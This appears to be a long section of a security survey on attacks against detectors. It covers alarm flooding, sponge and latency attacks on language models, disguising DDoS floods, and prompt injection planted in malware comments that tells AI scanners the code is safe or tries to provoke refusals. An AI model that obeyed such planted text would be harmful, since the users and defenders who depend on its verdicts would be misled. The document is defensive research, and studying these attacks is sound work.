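Alarm flooding also works against detectors that don't use machine learning. A rule-based intrusion detector, which watches network traffic for attacks, raises an alarm when traffic matches one of its rules, so anyone who can read the rules can send harmless traffic that matches them. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov extended the idea to learned models when they warned that operators might switch off a noisy detector. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, added an entry for the technique in May 2021. The entry, on "chaff data", describes attackers who send an AI system data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting its mistakes.

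The current entry also covers AI agents whose actions need a person's approval, since an attacker could overwhelm the reviewer with trivial requests. An older version reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, mentions only the detections. MITRE rates the technique "Feasible" rather than "Demonstrated" or "Realized", so the entry is not evidence that criminals flood analysts in this way.

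Some arithmetic shows how much damage a flood could do. Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 0.1% are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 950 true alarms and 999 false ones. If the staff can review 2,000 alarms a day, they get through all 1,949. An attacker then adds 5,000 decoys, harmless files built to set off the detector. Staff who choose 2,000 of the 6,949 alarms at random will reach, on average,

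> 950 × 2,000 / 6,949 ≈ 273

of the true ones. The detector still catches 95% of the malware, but people see only about 27% of it, and the attacker hasn't had to disguise a single malicious file. The decoys make up about 0.5% of the files scanned that day.

This matters most when the software takes no action on a flagged file until someone has reviewed it. If the software quarantines every flagged file automatically, the malware stays blocked during the flood, but so do the 999 harmless files flagged by mistake, and their owners wait longer to get them back.

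Reviewing 2,000 alarms a day allows only a quick look at each one. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, say that a detailed analysis of one program takes hours to weeks, even for an experienced analyst. They also note that analysts in security operations centres face hundreds or thousands of alerts, which leads to "alert fatigue".

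### Grouping and ranking alarms

Few teams would pick alarms at random. If the decoys are near-copies of one another, software can group them and show an analyst one example from each group. If the 5,000 decoys fall into 50 groups and every other alarm stays separate, the staff have 1,999 items to review and reach all 950 true alarms.

Ranking the alarms also helps if real malware tends to come first. Suppose 800 true alarms and 400 ordinary false ones rank above all the decoys. The staff read those 1,200, then choose their last 800 at random from the remaining 5,749 and find about 21 more true alarms.

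| How staff choose what to review | True alarms reached, out of 950 |
|---|---|
| No decoys, everything reviewed | 950 |
| 5,000 decoys, random choice | About 273 |
| 5,000 decoys in 50 groups | 950 |
| 5,000 decoys, most true alarms ranked above them | About 821 |
| 5,000 decoys, all ranked above the true alarms | 0 |

In the last row, ranking does worse than choosing at random. An attacker could try to cause this by raising the decoys' scores, as Kozák and Jureček did with harmless Windows programs. Their tools stopped as soon as the detector flagged a file, so their results don't show how easily decoys could outrank real malware. But an attacker could extend the same search to try to push scores further past the threshold.

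Grouping has a similar weakness. If an attacker makes 100 decoys that resemble one malicious file, all 101 files may end up in the same group. An analyst who opens one at random has about a 1% chance of picking the malware, and may dismiss the whole group after seeing a harmless file. It is safer to dismiss only files that match the reviewed one exactly, but then an attacker can defeat the grouping by making every decoy slightly different.

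### Complexity attacks and decompression bombs

A few inputs can be enough to overload a machine. An algorithmic-complexity attack uses an input of ordinary size that forces a program into its slowest case. For example, many programs store items in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each item to a slot. When the items spread out evenly, storing 10,000 of them takes roughly 10,000 steps. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one, for a total of about 50 million comparisons.

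Pattern matching can be even worse, because some matching software tries another way of dividing up the text whenever a match fails. With a badly written pattern, each extra character can double the number of possibilities, so 30 characters could mean about a billion attempts. Malware scanners and intrusion detectors are obvious targets because they match many patterns against data that strangers choose.

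A decompression bomb exploits a scanner's need to look inside archives. Long runs of repeated data compress extremely well, so a small archive can expand to many times its size. Nesting multiplies the effect, and if each archive holds ten more, six levels of nesting produce a million files. A scanner that unpacks everything can run out of memory or disk space, while one that stops early avoids this but may miss malware hidden deeper inside.

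None of these attacks needs to change a classifier's score, and they may take effect before the classifier runs. Even a detector with an excellent model can therefore fail in the software that prepares files for the model.

### Sponge examples

Sponge examples apply the same idea to the model itself. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as complexity attacks on models whose workload depends on the input. A sponge example makes a single request use a lot of computation, whereas an ordinary flood relies on the number of requests. The model's answer may still be correct, so a company that monitors only accuracy might not notice the attack.

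An attacker can overload a language model in several ways. The model divides text into pieces called tokens, and unusual strings need more tokens than familiar words. Sixteen characters of normal text might take four tokens, while the same length of nonsense might take sixteen. If the model compares every token with every other, four times as many tokens means sixteen times as many comparisons. An attacker can also use an input that triggers a very long reply, which the model must produce one token at a time.

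Other networks run on hardware that saves work by skipping calculations that involve zeros. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker can choose inputs that produce fewer zeros inside the network, so the hardware must perform more calculations.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2020. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), their inputs raised the energy use and response time of language models by a factor of roughly 30 when the attacker knew the model. In a black-box test of a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Image networks, which usually take pictures of a fixed size, used only 1–3% more energy. These models are now old, but the difference between language and image models is still informative because the attack depends on how much a model's workload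 can vary.

Later researchers extended the attack to other systems, including object detectors, whose final stage compares overlapping candidate objects. An attacker can fill an image with false candidates, and the number of comparisons can grow roughly with the square of the number of candidates. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues instead used poisoning to make the finished model slow on every input.

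Nobody appears to have demonstrated a sponge example against a malware or intrusion classifier. The survey by Gu and colleagues covers vehicle perception, networks that adjust their own workload, and language models, but security classifiers are outside its scope.

The design of common malware detectors may explain part of the gap. EMBER's decision trees receive the same number of features for every file, so the model does nearly the same amount of computation each time. The version of MalConv that Demetrio and colleagues attacked reads at most the first megabyte of a file. An attacker therefore has little opportunity to slow either model with sponge examples, and would probably have more success slowing the software that unpacks files and calculates features.

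Detectors whose workload grows with file size are easier to overload. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that programs range from several kilobytes to several gigabytes. Raff and colleagues note that malware authors have long padded files to make them too large to analyse. Cutting every file to a fixed length prevents the extra work, but the detector then misses anything past the cut. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a 100 MB program with malicious code near the end, which looks identical to the clean program once the detector has cut off the end.

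A large slowdown in a model may have little effect on the whole system. Suppose a scan takes two seconds, of which the classifier uses five milliseconds. Making the classifier ten times slower adds 45 milliseconds to the scan, or about 2%. Gu and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring only the model's slowdown, when the consequences also depend on spare capacity, existing time limits and whether delayed work piles up.

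### ThinkTrap and the servers behind language models

The best recent evidence of large slowdowns comes from language models, which some security teams now use to examine suspicious files. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for short prompts that make a model write as much as possible. Their attacker sees only the model's replies. Testing every combination of 20 tokens would take far too long, so the search works on a list of 20 numbers, which a fixed random formula converts into a prompt. It tries several lists, measures the length of each reply, and moves towards the lists that produced the longest replies.

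The team tried this on eight models, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and an ordinary model, Llama 3.2. They stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens. For four models, the search used about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose reply reached this limit, and for the others it needed up to 100,000. At 2025 prices, the examples in the paper cost between 2 and 44 cents. The prompts usually worked much less well on other models, except those trained with the same set of example answers.

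Li and colleagues report that, on private servers, response times rose by a factor of up to 100 and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal at only five to ten requests a minute. They sent only limited trial queries to commercial services, which showed that those models can produce very long replies but did not show that anyone could bring the services down.

One of the private servers had four consumer graphics cards. Each prompt kept it busy for around four minutes, and ten prompts arrived every minute. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made little difference, and the server still slowed markedly with a limit of 256. A limit of 128 worked, but it would make the service useless for many tasks.

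Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that attacks of this type did little harm to other users of a modern server. The server used continuous batching, which lets a waiting request start as soon as any other request finishes, so ordinary requests could start without waiting for the attacker's long ones to finish. When 50–75% of requests were hostile, ordinary users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first token of a reply.

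These results are compatible because the protection that Wang and colleagues describe holds while the server has enough memory, and the small server in the ThinkTrap test had run out. Wang and colleagues also filled a server's memory with long replies, then added just enough work to make it repeatedly pause and restart other people's requests. The wait for the first token rose to between 75 and 742 times its normal length. A company that analyses malware with a language model should therefore test the whole server under load, since the length of the model's longest reply is a poor guide to how other users will be affected.

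### The cost of examining one file

Raff and colleagues report that AI agents in a Cisco study spent 46 minutes analysing one piece of malware that was fairly small and had no significant defences against analysis. At that rate, one computer could examine 31 files a day, and the 5,000 decoys from the earlier example would keep about 160 computers busy for a full day. An attacker who already has one suitable file could probably make thousands of slightly different copies in far less time.

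The 46-minute figure matches one published result from a test by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, on an old sample of IcedID malware with about 37 functions. The researchers gave two language models the same three tasks. The slowest task, describing and renaming all the remaining unknown functions, took 46 minutes and 8 seconds on a model running on a desktop computer, and the researchers had to repeat the request several times before it finished. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a cloud model, did that task in 11 minutes and 24 seconds for $13.24. It did all three tasks in about 33 minutes for $17.24.

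The faster model therefore saves time, but at $17.24 per file, 5,000 decoys would cost the defender about $86,000. That total is only an illustration, since prices and models have changed since the test, but any charge per file lets an attacker run up the bill. MITRE calls this "cost harvesting" and lists it separately from attacks that stop a service. In one variant, the attacker plants text in the data to make an AI agent carry out expensive, unnecessary steps.

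AI analysis can still be faster than human work. A malware analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) found that two newer models needed 30 minutes to write a script that had taken six hours by hand, though the analyst would allow another hour to check and improve the result. Faster analysis reduces the attacker's advantage, but the attacker still gains whenever a decoy takes less effort to make than to dismiss.

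### Time limits, quotas and staged analysis

A time limit stops one file from occupying a machine indefinitely. The operator can measure how long ordinary files take and set the limit somewhat higher. Gu and colleagues stress that a limit has to restrict the work going into an expensive stage. Restricting only the results may not help: an object detector that reports at most 100 objects, for example, may already have compared thousands of candidates. A malware scanner should therefore limit how much data it unpacks, since a limit on the length of its report would come too late.

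An attacker can also exploit time limits to lower accuracy. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) describes systems in which a fast model gets help from a slower, more accurate one. An attacker who creates enough congestion can remove the benefit of the slower model while the service still responds promptly. A malware detector that skips its sandbox whenever the queue is long would have this weakness, so its operator must decide how to treat files that time out.

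Quotas restrict how much work each user can demand. Li and colleagues tested one that let each request produce a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before going to the back of the queue. The quota kept the service running under their attack, whereas a filter that looked for repetitive replies failed after a few dozen hostile prompts. But legitimate requests for long answers became slower, and an attacker with many accounts could still fill the queue. Quotas are harder to apply to malware scanning, because anyone can send an email attachment and sender addresses are easy to fake.

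Staged analysis reserves slower methods for files that faster ones cannot classify. A system might first discard exact and near copies of files it has already examined, then run a static model, then a sandbox, and send only the remaining files to an AI agent or a person. Evidence from early stages can also speed up later ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested an AI agent that looks for malicious intent in instruction files written for other AI agents. The median analysis took 320 seconds when the agent had only the file's contents, and between 89 and 109 seconds when it also had evidence from static analysis, dynamic analysis or both. These times exclude the earlier stages, so the whole system saved less time and may have saved none on some files.

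An attacker who knows about the stages can target the scores that send a file from one stage to the next. Suppose the static model passes files that score below 0.2, blocks those above 0.9 and sends the rest for further analysis. The attacker could use the search methods from evasion attacks to produce harmless files that score about 0.5, each of which would go on to the slowest and most resource-intensive stage. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied already left experts with thousands of uncertain pages to review in one month.

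## Can attack traffic be disguised from a learned network defence?

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many computers at once to send a target more traffic than it can handle. The attacker usually controls these computers, called bots, without their owners' knowledge. Some of these floods fill the target's network connection with data. An HTTP flood instead requests so many web pages that the servers can't keep up, even though each request may look normal. A network defence tries to drop the flood before it reaches the servers, so the attacker has a reason to make it look like ordinary traffic.

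### How a detector recognises a flood

Encryption hides the contents of most web traffic, and examining every packet takes a lot of computing power, so many detectors work from flow records. A flow is a series of packets with the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol, and its record typically gives the start time, duration and number of packets and bytes. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features that detectors calculate from traffic into four groups: length (such as the average packet size), count, time (such as the gaps between packets) and speed (such as bytes per second).

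A flood may differ from ordinary use more in the timing of its requests than in the content of any single request. Someone who opens a web page sets off a burst of requests for text and images, then reads for a while. A simple bot might request the same page twice a second without a break.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tanchun*, compared five recordings of real HTTP floods with ordinary web traffic. Single flows were hard to tell apart, but the difference became much clearer when the team combined all flows between the same two addresses. Their detector, also called Tanchun, divides this combined traffic into one-second slots and passes 15 slots at a time to a neural network. During training, the network learns broad descriptions of the traffic, such as how intense or regular it is, so it depends less on exact volumes.

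The detector depended heavily on timing. It reached an F1 score of 0.955 out of 1 when the team trained it on a flood from one attack tool and tested it on floods from others. The score fell to 0.292 when the team replaced the sequence of slots with totals for the whole 15 seconds.

### How many bots a quiet flood needs

Each bot can avoid attention by sending less, but the bots together still have to exhaust the target. If *N* bots can each send *r* requests per second without being detected, the attack succeeds only if

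> *N* × *r* > *C* − *L*

where *C* is the number of requests per second that the servers can handle and *L* is the number they already receive from ordinary users. Suppose a site can handle 50,000 requests per second and normally receives 30,000, which leaves 20,000 to spare. An attacker whose bots can each send 100 requests per second needs just over 200 of them. If the detector forces each bot down to two requests per second, the attacker needs more than 10,000.

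A good detector therefore makes a flood harder to carry out but doesn't rule it out. Two requests per second is realistic, since Li and colleagues took the figure from an attack that the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2023. An attacker needs fewer bots if each request takes the servers more work, as complicated searches do. Slow attacks such as Slowloris instead use up a server's connections by holding many of them open. The attacker has to open more connections than the server has spare, but can send very little data.

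Tanchun could detect bots that sent requests slowly when its training data included such low-rate traffic. In a test with two requests per second from each bot, it reached an F1 score of 0.999, against 0.878 and 0.752 for two older detectors, NetVigil and HyperVision, which rely more on traffic volume. In a harder test, the team trained the detectors on a full-speed flood, then deleted some of each bot's flows from the test records. All of them performed worse as the rate fell, though Tanchun remained the best. An attacker who cuts each bot's rate by 75% needs four times as many bots to send the same traffic, so evading a detector this way makes the flood harder to carry out.

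The score of 0.999 probably overstates how well the detector works. The team generated the low-rate attack and mixed it with ordinary traffic recorded on a different network, so the model may partly have learned to tell the two networks apart.

### Disguising real packets

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that an attacker can disguise a flood without slowing it. The attack, NetMasquerade, changes the delays between real packets and inserts filler packets that the receiving computer discards, but leaves the contents of the original packets unchanged.

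The team first trained a neural network to fill in hidden packet sizes and delays in more than a million flows of ordinary traffic. A reinforcement-learning agent then chose where to alter a malicious flow, and the network supplied values typical of ordinary traffic at that point. The agent gained points when more of the original packets got past the detector and lost points for each change. For floods, the reward also depended on the sending rate, which discouraged the agent from slowing the attack down to hide it.

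The team replayed recordings of 12 attacks against six detectors and allowed at most ten changes per flow. On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows escaped detection. Two of the attacks were floods. One abused SSDP, a protocol that devices use to find each other, and the other was a SYN flood, which sends the opening packets of many connections without completing them. The table compares NetMasquerade with random changes to the delays, for five of the detectors:

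| Detector | SSDP flood, random delays | SSDP flood, NetMasquerade | SYN flood, random delays | SYN flood, NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Under 1% | Over 99.9% | 25.5% | 94.7% |
| FlowLens | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 76.6% | Over 99.9% |
| NetBeacon | 52.9% | Over 99.9% | 18.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Recurrent neural network | 4.6% | 98.3% | 58.2% | 98.9% |
| Kitsune | 23.8% | 82.2% | 37.4% | 93.3% |

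Even at NetMasquerade's lowest rate, 82.2%, an attacker would need to send only about 22% more traffic to deliver the same volume to the target.

The disguised floods used almost the same bandwidth as the originals. The two bandwidth distributions differed by 0.009 for the SSDP flood and 0.013 for the SYN flood, on a scale where 0 means identical. The disguised floods would therefore probably have done about as much damage, but the team did not aim them at a server to measure whether its users lost service.

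An attacker using NetMasquerade needs to know only whether the defence lets a flow through. To find out, the attacker sends harmless probes with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack and checks whether a computer behind the detector replies. Against NetBeacon, the attack reached 35.6% of its final success rate with 200 probes and 88.9% with 1,000. When 5% of the feedback was false, the success rate fell by only about six percentage points on average.

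The method assumes that the detector stays the same while the attacker probes it, and that the defence drops suspicious packets without blocking the address they came from. Liu and colleagues suggest that defenders vary the model at random so the attacker has no fixed target. They also tested BARS, a defence with a guarantee against small changes to the features. It gave little protection because inserting a few packets changed the features by more than the guarantee covered.

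### Changing only the numbers

Many other experiments alter feature values and never send the traffic, which leaves the attacker's main difficulty untested. You et al. took an intermediate approach. Their agent modified each recorded attack one packet at a time, by adding padding, changing delays or setting extra flags, then recalculated the features of the whole flow so that the totals and averages agreed with each other. Between 87% and 94% of the slow denial-of-service flows that six models had previously detected then escaped detection, depending on the model.

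It is less clear that those flows would still have worked. Slow attacks depend on a low sending rate, and the agent's padding tended to raise it. On average, the rate differed from the original by between 33% and 63%. The researchers left out fast floods because they thought these do not need to evade detection. But a flood aimed at a site behind a DDoS filter would need to evade the filter. Leaving out floods also excludes the attacks that are hardest to disguise without making them less harmful.

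The attacker in this study also had more help than the paper's threat model allows. Under that threat model, the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, but in the experiment the agent saw those features and learned from the probabilities the detector assigned to each flow.

*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an older tool, Hydra, that reduced several classifiers' detection of SYN floods from 100% to 0% by changing the payload size, the packet rate, and the balance of traffic in the two directions. But lowering the packet rate also lowers *N* × *r*, so a flood that every detector misses may again be too weak to do much harm.

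Some experiments produce records of traffic that could not exist. Ten packets with an average length of 100 bytes contain 1,000 bytes in total, so an attacker can't halve the average without changing the number of packets or the total. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks ignore such rules.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks, mostly borrowed from image research, against an intrusion detector and checked whether each altered record described possible traffic. For example, a record could not belong to two protocols at once, and its protocol had to support its service. For one attack, 80.3% of the records were impossible, the highest share of the seven. Removing the impossible records reduced the measured effect of most attacks by between 52% and 99.8%. They did not check whether the remaining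 traffic would still do harm, so the true effect could be smaller still. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore treats successful changes to features only as a weakness in the model.

The data are often old as well. Grini and colleagues used NSL-KDD, a revised version of a late-1990s dataset, and You and colleagues used it for one of their tests in 2026. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, evaded eleven types of classifier on NSL-KDD and a newer dataset, but acknowledged that both have quality problems, including how their creators generated the traffic. A detector trained on such data may be easy to fool for reasons that no longer apply to real networks.

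Attacks that never query the detector may still need inside knowledge. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that several of them rely on a substitute detector or a model of ordinary traffic, which the attacker has to train on data resembling the victim's own network. An outsider would find such data hard to collect.

Most of these tests also do not update the defender. *NetGuise* (2026), a study of disguising traffic from network censors, retrained the censor on the previous round's disguised traffic, and the evasion rate fell every time. To catch the disguised traffic that still got through, the censor would have to treat more traffic as suspicious, which would risk blocking legitimate users.

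### Getting legitimate users blocked

An attacker can deliberately make a defence block the people it is meant to serve. The damage depends on what the defence does after it detects an attack. Dropping only the suspicious packets limits the harm, but blocking their source address can cut off everyone who shares it. Offices and mobile networks often put many users behind one address. An attacker who controls one computer on such a network could send obvious attack traffic from it and get the other users blocked too.

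An attacker who forges the source address doesn't need a computer on the victim's network. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (2020) explains that nothing in an Internet packet proves its source address is genuine. This makes possible the attack that Barreno and colleagues sketched in 2010, in which an intrusion appears to come from a legitimate machine and an automatic defence cuts that machine off.

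Some national censorship systems keep blocking traffic between two computers for a while after they detect forbidden content. In 2021, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues demonstrated on these systems, in *Your Censor is My Censor*, that an outsider can send forged packets with such content to keep two innocent computers cut off from each other.

*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, by Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in China's filtering of QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic that runs on the simpler protocol UDP. According to Lantern, an online collection of censorship research findings, one machine sending forged packets could make the firewall drop all UDP traffic between a chosen computer in China and one abroad for 180 seconds. The researchers reported the problem in early 2025. By mid-March the firewall no longer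 blocked in both directions, but the attack still worked from inside China.

Both systems used fixed rules, so these cases don't show how easily an attacker could trigger a learned detector. But they show that a defence can detect an attack correctly and still respond wrongly. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag the forged packets, because they really are attack traffic, and the defence would then act against the wrong person.

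Forged addresses also weaken detectors that look for suspicious sources. One machine can appear to be thousands, each sending very little, so a limit on each source no longer restrains the attacker. *SweepSketch* (2026) tested source-based methods on floods spread across many addresses in the target's network, and none had an F1 score above 0.049. Its own detector uses only destinations, so it can identify the network under attack but not which senders to block.

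Network operators can prevent much address forgery by dropping packets whose source addresses don't belong to the network that sent them. Not all operators do this, and *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (2015) cites an estimate, now old, that about 20% of the Internet still allowed forged packets. Customers of such networks may have their legitimate traffic blocked. *Protecting Public-Access Sites Against Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* describes a filtering scheme in which a victim who can't trust individual addresses has to block everything forwarded by the same router.

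TCP, which most websites use, offers some protection against forged source addresses. The server answers the first packet with an unpredictable number, which the client has to acknowledge before the connection opens. An attacker using someone else's address normally never sees the number, so an HTTP flood from forged addresses can't make requests. SYN floods and many UDP floods can still use forged addresses because they don't need to complete this exchange.

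The protection works only if the defence checks for it before blocking anyone. According to Lantern's summary of the 2021 study, censors could remove the weakness by verifying the numbers in TCP packets before dropping traffic. Tanchun's flow records contain only times, packet counts and byte counts for incoming traffic, which are not enough to confirm that a connection opened. A company that used such a detector to block addresses automatically would need another component to confirm the connection first.

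## What changes when the detector is a language model?

Many security teams now use a language model to read suspicious files. The model receives code and text from the file, then writes a verdict or explains to an analyst what the code does. A malware author can therefore attack the detector by adding ordinary words to the file. If the words are in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, the malware works as before.

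### From a file to a written verdict

The model rarely receives a compiled program in its raw form. Tools first extract material that a model can read, such as text strings, imported functions and section names. A decompiler may also turn the machine code back into something like source code. A script is already text, so the system can pass on the whole file. Software then places this material after the company's own instructions, which might ask whether the file is malicious, and sends everything to the model as one piece of text. If *I* stands for the instructions and *T*(*z*) for the text taken from file *z*, the verdict is

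> *M*(*I* + *T*(*z*))

where *M* is the model and the plus sign means that one text follows the other.

In a detector like EMBER's, each feature has a fixed place in a list of numbers. An attacker who adds text to a file can change some of the numbers, but not the detector's task. A language model has no such fixed places, so it has to work out from wording and layout which part of its input is the company's instruction and which part is the file. If the file contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Placing text in data so that a language model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. David Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, written for the software security company JFrog, compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a user types text into a form and a database runs it as a command.

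An attacker who plants text in a program avoids the hardest part of ordinary evasion, which is keeping the altered program working. A comment can't break the program, and writing one takes little skill and doesn't require gradients or a substitute model.

A quick verdict from a language model is also cheap enough for a company to use early in the process. In *MARS*, a study of malware triage, Choi (2026) had six models classify Windows and Linux programs from extracted evidence. The models' median times ranged from 2 to 29 seconds per file, and the estimated cost was $3 to $6 per thousand files. The full analysis that Cisco Talos tested cost $17.24 for one file. But if the model makes the first decision, its mistakes can determine whether anything else examines the file.

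### Misleading the model or stopping it

An attacker can plant text to make the model report that the malware is harmless (an integrity attack) or to keep it from giving any verdict (an availability attack).

One way to stop the model from analyzing a malicious file is to provoke a refusal. An attacker can put text about a topic such as weapons at the top of the file so that the model's safety filter rejects the whole request, even though the analyst only wanted to know what the file does. The rejection is an induced false positive, like those Zhang and colleagues produced.

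An attacker can also fill the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. If a file is too long, the software has to cut it or give up, and the cut may remove the malicious code before the file reaches the model. Sponge examples also exploit a model's limits, but they are designed to make it run longer.

The damage depends on what the scanner does when the model returns no verdict. If the scanner treats a missing verdict as a clean result, the malware gets through, just as it would if the model had misclassified it. If the scanner blocks every file without a verdict, it keeps the malware out, but an attacker can get a harmless file blocked by planting the same text in it.

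### Attempts in real malware

Attackers were already putting text aimed at AI scanners in their code before 2026. The Hacker News (2025) describes a package uploaded in February 2024 to npm, the main public repository for JavaScript code, with a sentence assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. People had downloaded the package 18,988 times by December 2025, which shows that it stayed available for a long time but not that the sentence changed any scanner's verdict. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing an instruction for a model to report finding nothing. When Check Point ran the sample through its own analysis system, the model still flagged the file.

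The technique became more prominent in June 2026, during a campaign that spread variants of a worm called Shai-Hulud through npm and PyPI, the equivalent repository for Python. The worm stole passwords and access keys from software developers. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected package versions. In the newer PyPI packages, the main malicious file began with a long comment that combined fake system instructions with material likely to make a model refuse and so stop its analysis. StepSecurity, another company that examined the campaign, found text that tried to mislead the model by telling it to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

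Socket considers this a practical trick against simple systems that pass the start of a file directly to a language model. Other methods, such as signatures, entropy checks and behavioural rules, still work because the malicious code is still there after the comment.

*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a similar attempt against a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a request for weapons instructions into a comment in a script that installed a loader, which the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and calls it a very simple form of prompt injection. That label is a little loose, since the text can work by triggering the model's safety filter, even if the model follows no instruction. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious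 code, apparently to fill the context window.

Phishers have tried something closer to the spammers' old trick of adding innocent words. According to IT Brew, the email security company Sublime Security found phishing messages with large amounts of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One message contained an entire romance novel. A Sublime engineer said the company did not see the trick work.

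The intent in most of these cases is hard to dispute, because the planted text has no function when the malware runs. None of these reports names a security product that let malware through because of planted text, so it is unclear whether the tactic has ever succeeded against a company's defences. ESET, for instance, reports what UAC-0099 tried to do but gives no evidence that a scanner in Ukraine refused to read the script.

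JFrog's test comes closest to showing a real failure. Cohen gave several models a file from the Shai-Hulud campaign, using chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local computer. Safety filters blocked the analysis in every setup that used Anthropic's Claude. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's response through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen analyzed the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

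In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malicious code when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model would not necessarily have helped, because the filter discarded a correct analysis. But the test used one file, and the companies may have changed their filters since June. Cohen also tested models rather than complete security products, and a refusal would make a product miss a malicious file only if the product lets files through when the model refuses.

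The lack of known failures is weak evidence that the technique doesn't work because, as with gradient attacks, defenders may never notice a success.

### How often planted text works

Ryan Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Cisco Talos, 2026) is the broadest study of such text in real malware. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is FRUITSHELL, whose script has a two-line comment telling AI systems that the code is harmless. Over the following 15 months, Talos found exactly the same comment in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor in authorised attack testing and later found it in unrelated malware.

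Such copying shows that the technique is easy to adopt, but it is poor evidence that the technique works, because an attacker loses almost nothing by pasting in two lines without testing them. In Talos's tests, even the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of runs.

A 35% success rate could still be useful to someone who sends malware to many companies. Running the model several times would probably lower that rate less than independent runs would, because a text that fools a model once has a better than average chance of fooling it again. If the runs were independent, an attacker would fool the model three times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.35³).

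Cloudflare (2026) tested planted text on a larger scale after finding it on its own network. The company lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers, and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. They then inserted between one and 1,000 such comments at random places in 100 Workers they knew to be malicious or abusive, and used 18,400 requests to have seven models judge the results.

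The most vulnerable model, one of the cheaper ones, detected 90% of the scripts when they had no planted comments and 67% when they had as few as 20. Adding many more comments was often counterproductive, so an attacker who relies on persuasion does best with only a few. With 1,000 comments, another of the cheaper models flagged 91% of the scripts, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test didn't measure how many harmless scripts that model would also flag.

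Detection across all models was lowest, at 53%, when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. Cloudflare attributes this to comments that influence the model without being conspicuous. File size may explain part of the low rate, because the same number of comments takes up a smaller share of a longer file, and the models did badly on long files anyway.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that false context in a file changed the verdicts of some frontier models, and that a defensive prompt helped only partly.

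### Why volume did more than persuasion

File size had the largest effect in Cloudflare's test. The models detected only 12–18% of files over 3 MB, whether or not the files contained planted comments. These files were mostly ordinary library code, which programmers routinely bundle with their own.

Truncation is part of the explanation. The model with the smallest context window could take in about 376 KB of a script, and the one with the largest about 2.8 MB. Cloudflare cut off whatever didn't fit, and a model couldn't find code in the missing part, however well it reasoned. The longest script in the collection was 6.3 MB, so the first model could have received at most 6% of it and the second at most 44%.

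Cloudflare also found that a few malicious lines were hard to pick out of a large amount of harmless code, even when all of it fit in the model's input. Large volumes of code are harder to defend against than a planted assurance that the code is safe. The assurance is itself suspicious, but many legitimate programs include bundled libraries, so blocking every large script would also block a great deal of legitimate software.

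Too much input caused a different failure in Choi's study. The software that collected evidence limited the number of text strings it took from each program but not their length, and some strings ran to millions of characters. For 11 malicious programs, the evidence ranged from 2.9 to 25.2 MB, and all six models failed to return a usable answer. The other requests failed only 0.34% of the time. As far as the study shows, nobody had designed the 11 programs to stop a language model.

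When Choi added a lot of unrelated material to the evidence for other files, the share of malware detected did not clearly change. But the models became less likely to label harmless programs as harmless, by 5.5 to 11 percentage points when they gave a direct verdict. Padding may therefore cause false alarms or uncertain verdicts even when it doesn't hide malware.

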